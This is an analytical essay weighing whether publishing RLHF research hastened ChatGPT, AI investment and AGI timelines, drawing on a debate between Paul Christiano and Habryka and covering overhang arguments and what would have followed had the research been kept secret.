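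The complaint is fair about OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety researchers at DeepMind. It applies less to Meta or Baidu, which had commercial reasons to want a good chatbot whatever the safety researchers did. So it casts more doubt on whether RLHF chatbots would have arrived by 2022 than on whether they would have arrived at all.

The essay's writer cites the finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to one more than 100 times its size, and adds that the larger model had gone through supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI compared the small model with the original GPT-3, so the finding doesn't show that reinforcement learning beat supervised training by such a margin.

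Habryka also thought that supporters of RLHF had made conflicting arguments, telling him both that it would have little commercial effect and that it might well not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had never believed the second claim. He thought the benefit came from doing the work early, so that researchers could move on to the harder problems that RLHF does not solve.

An early start can benefit companies as well. In an earlier discussion of InstructGPT, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "being adopted more quickly than it otherwise would", and counted this in the research's favour. A sceptic in the same discussion worried that safety researchers were helping companies get products to market sooner and freeing those companies to do other work on capabilities. Christiano can consistently argue that this help was worth little in 2019, when hardly anyone was selling language models,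 but that is harder to argue for 2022, when OpenAI had customers who wanted models that followed instructions.

### How the papers changed what people believed

The argument that companies ignored RLHF because it was not worth much holds only if they had judged it correctly. Christiano's memories suggest they had not. He recalls that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and many alignment researchers agreed. Their objection was about cost, not the risk of producing a dangerous or deceptive system.

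A team that believed learning from human feedback required too many human judgments had no reason to try it, even if it could have written the algorithm in a week. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) showed that a simulated robot could learn a backflip from 900 comparisons. This result was useful even though it described no new technique, because it lowered the amount of human feedback a team would expect to need.

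Opinion had changed a lot by the time of InstructGPT. The sceptic who worried about helping companies assumed that big developers would train on human feedback by default, because their products would embarrass them otherwise. Another participant remembered that a decade earlier people had wondered how anyone could write human values into a reward function by hand, and called the change progress.

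People who had lived through this change were poorly placed to judge whether it would have happened without the papers, because a method can easily seem obvious once it has worked. This problem applies less to Christiano than to most, since he was already arguing for the approach in 2015. But he also remembers how few others thought it could work, which counts against his confidence that they would have adopted it anyway.

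On the other hand, the objection about cost might have faded by itself. A model trained on a large part of the internet needs much less human feedback than a robot that starts from nothing, and OpenAI changed GPT-2's writing style with 5,000 judgements. Christiano's team also discussed the possibility that later models would predict people's judgements well enough to make new ones unnecessary. Anthropic did something close to this at the end of 2022, when it used an AI model to judge whether answers were harmful. Anyone working with a model as good as GPT-3 would probably have noticed that a small amount of human feedback had a large effect.

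The papers also failed to persuade many of the people who might have used them. Much of the Llama 2 team at Meta still preferred supervised data when it started work, although the InstructGPT paper was already public, and changed its mind only after trying reinforcement learning. The people whose views changed most seem to have been those close to the original research, who took their new belief with them to DeepMind and Anthropic. Papers about robots or Reddit summaries evidently did not convince most other companies.

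### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Habryka's argument depends on RLHF being a major reason for ChatGPT's success. He credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact because he saw it as the only substantial difference from GPT-3. Another critic made the same point by comparing ChatGPT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users provoked into posting abuse in 2016. He thought AI would have remained a minor story in the newspapers if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay.

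Christiano gave more credit to the product. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, while earlier models were meant for programmers. ChatGPT also had a better underlying model, was easy to try, and reached people who had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

Others agreed with him. One participant in a related discussion said that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was an obvious step towards selling it, and that several groups had taken that step at about the same time as InstructGPT. Customers could already use a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions, and it had not become popular. The participant thought ChatGPT succeeded because its interface was much more intuitive than the page where OpenAI had let people try its earlier models. A supporter of the same view thought a chatbot made with cruder methods would have excited journalists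 and investors just as much.

Some users did notice improvements in ChatGPT. One had struggled to get interesting dialogue out of text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out, but conceded that better prompts might have helped with the earlier model. Another noticed that ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for longer, but did not think RLHF was the cause.

Two other products suggest that neither RLHF nor an easy interface was enough on its own to make ChatGPT popular. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF, a few days before ChatGPT, but sold it through the API, and it did not attract millions of users. Meta had put BlenderBot 3, which was trained without reinforcement learning, on a free public website that August, and it attracted far less attention than ChatGPT. But BlenderBot's underlying model was weaker than GPT-3.5, which may explain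 the difference.

We have no example of a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 with careful supervised training but no RLHF, and offered on a free web page as ChatGPT was. OpenAI's tests suggest that it would have given noticeably worse answers than ChatGPT, but they don't show whether the public would have cared.

### Putting numbers on ChatGPT's release

Habryka first estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano found this unreasonable, partly because he thought Habryka meant investment in OpenAI. Habryka meant the whole industry, and guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano was then willing to accept the estimate.

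Another participant thought Habryka's total was too high. If four large technology companies each spent $50 billion, with $2 going on equipment for every $1 on salaries, each would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI at $300,000 a year. The participant suggested $50 billion for the major companies combined. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka had allowed for start-ups and new organisations gives $150 billion. $10 billion is nearly 7% of that, a larger share than under Habryka's estimate.

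Christiano had also objected that Habryka was crediting ChatGPT with more than its share. GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and OpenAI's existence had also affected investment, and he thought effects of this size would add up to far more variation than there was. He later pointed out a flaw in his own objection. Independent effects combine by adding their squares, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, it takes 100 independent effects of $10 billion each to account for that (100 × 10² = 100²). An effect of $10 billion was therefore easier to believe than his objection had implied.

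The two men still disagreed about how much sooner the extra money would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do.

| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | Accepts $10 billion, or 2–5% | $10 billion |
| Effect of that money compared with ordinary AI investment | Makes no adjustment | 3 to 5 times as great, because more of it aims at AGI |
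| Effect of the race between companies | Some acceleration beyond the money | A small chance of a very large effect |
| Delay to AGI if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano estimated that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Multiplying one or two weeks by Habryka's factor of 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks. That factor explains much of the gap between their estimates, and the possibility of a damaging race must account for most of the rest. Habryka described the factor as very uncertain. It comes from his earlier guess that money spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as money spent on research aimed directly at it.

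Christiano also thought that the public would soon have discovered how good language models were, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought it forward by 15 weeks at most. Habryka's range of 8–16 weeks for the delay to AGI then looks high, because it requires half or more of that time to carry through to AGI, even though companies have years to catch up. However, without ChatGPT's example, OpenAI might not have offered GPT-4 to the public as a free or easy chatbot, and a race between large companies could have lasting effects that have little to do with when it started.

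Later reporting supports Habryka on how strongly companies reacted. According to Hao's book, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, urged colleagues after GPT-3 to combine their computing power and train one very large model, but Google's leaders agreed only after ChatGPT alarmed them. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no one in China would have given a team $1 billion for an expensive technology with no clear purpose, and that investors there committed only after seeing ChatGPT. These accounts concern spending on large models in general, but they suggest that executives who had been able to read the InstructGPT paper for months needed to see the product before they acted.

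These estimates are hard to convert into an effect of publishing the papers. If Habryka is right about the 8–16 weeks, and right that RLHF accounts for half of that, a world without RLHF research would have reached AGI four to eight weeks later, minus whatever time other researchers would have made up. But if OpenAI had done the research and kept it secret, there would have been no delay by this route, because OpenAI could still have built ChatGPT.

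### Would the delay have lasted?

Christiano thinks that even if holding back RLHF had worked, it would have achieved less than critics suppose. People would have kept underestimating language models, then invested faster once they discovered their mistake. He calls this an overhang and expects it to cancel most of the benefit of going slowly. He would also rather companies were already spending $10 billion than $1 billion on a training run by the time AI can transform society, because spending would then have less room to increase suddenly. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

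*What just happened?* argues in reply that progress usually takes time, so doing something earlier lets people do more later. An overhang argument works only if something else is the real limit on progress. The piece says that supporters of rapid progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness have each pointed to limits elsewhere, and that if all of these advance together, little is left to slow progress. The best candidate for a remaining limit was the supply of computing hardware. But AI investment made up 39% of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025, which suggests that money can move quickly to relieve a shortage.

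This is a good reason to distrust overhang arguments as a general excuse, but it does not refute the particular claim about RLHF, which is that a capable model remains capable whether or not anyone has made it pleasant to use. Once developers learned to make such models useful, they would have had several years' improvement to sell at once. How much of the lost time they would have recovered depends on whether investors would have paid for larger models in the meantime, and before ChatGPT many were unwilling to. The essay leaves open whether speeding up AI has been bad for the world overall.

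One participant in the exchange thought that the early public shock of ChatGPT and the new image generators might make ordinary people take AI's risks more seriously, and that large companies might support regulation that their smaller competitors could not afford. But Habryka thought regulation would be much harder to achieve with both Microsoft and Google committed to AI.

### If OpenAI had kept the research secret

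Keeping the method secret would have been difficult from the start. DeepMind co-wrote the 2017 paper, so OpenAI could not have suppressed it alone. In 2018, DeepMind also published its own plan for extending the method. A realistic alternative history therefore begins later, with OpenAI withholding its four papers on language.

DeepMind and Anthropic would have lost little without publication, because Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and several OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. Staff who leave a company still know which experiments worked, even if it asks them not to share its methods. The people who left OpenAI also took more than knowledge of RLHF. Hao reports that Irving, soon after joining DeepMind, circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI that argued for larger language models.

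Anthropic might also have published its method and comparisons anyway. Most other developers would have lacked a public recipe only if all three laboratories had withheld theirs, and in 2022 each had its own reasons to publish.

If none of them had published, Meta, Baidu and the rest would still have learned from ChatGPT's release that a good chatbot was possible and worth a great deal of money, but not how to make one. Even with the InstructGPT paper, outsiders spent most of 2022 wrongly believing that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning. With no paper, competitors would probably have begun with supervised fine-tuning, which needs no secret knowledge. They could also have trained their models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. By OpenAI's figures, supervised training gives roughly half the improvement that customers noticed.

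To get the rest, they would have had to think of optimising a learned reward and then make it work. The ingredients were in print in older work on robots and games and in the papers of Jaques and Böhm. They would have lacked practical help: the evidence that the method worked on a very large model, the warning about optimising too hard, the advice on managing labellers, and the comparisons themselves. Even with all of this, the team at Fudan needed long experiments to learn which settings mattered. Rafailov and colleagues might also have taken longer to find direct preference optimization, which they derived from the objective in OpenAI's papers.

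A research group in Prague provides one small example of researchers holding ideas back. It has said that in early 2023 it recognised how much language models would gain from space to write down their reasoning and from software that helps them act. It wrote nothing about this because it did not want to speed up AI, but developers built both within two years anyway. These ideas were simpler than RLHF and many people were already thinking about them, so the example is better evidence about obvious ideas than about difficult ones. Such cases are hard to count because a group that decides not to publish usually leaves no record.

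My own estimate would be a range, and a wide one.
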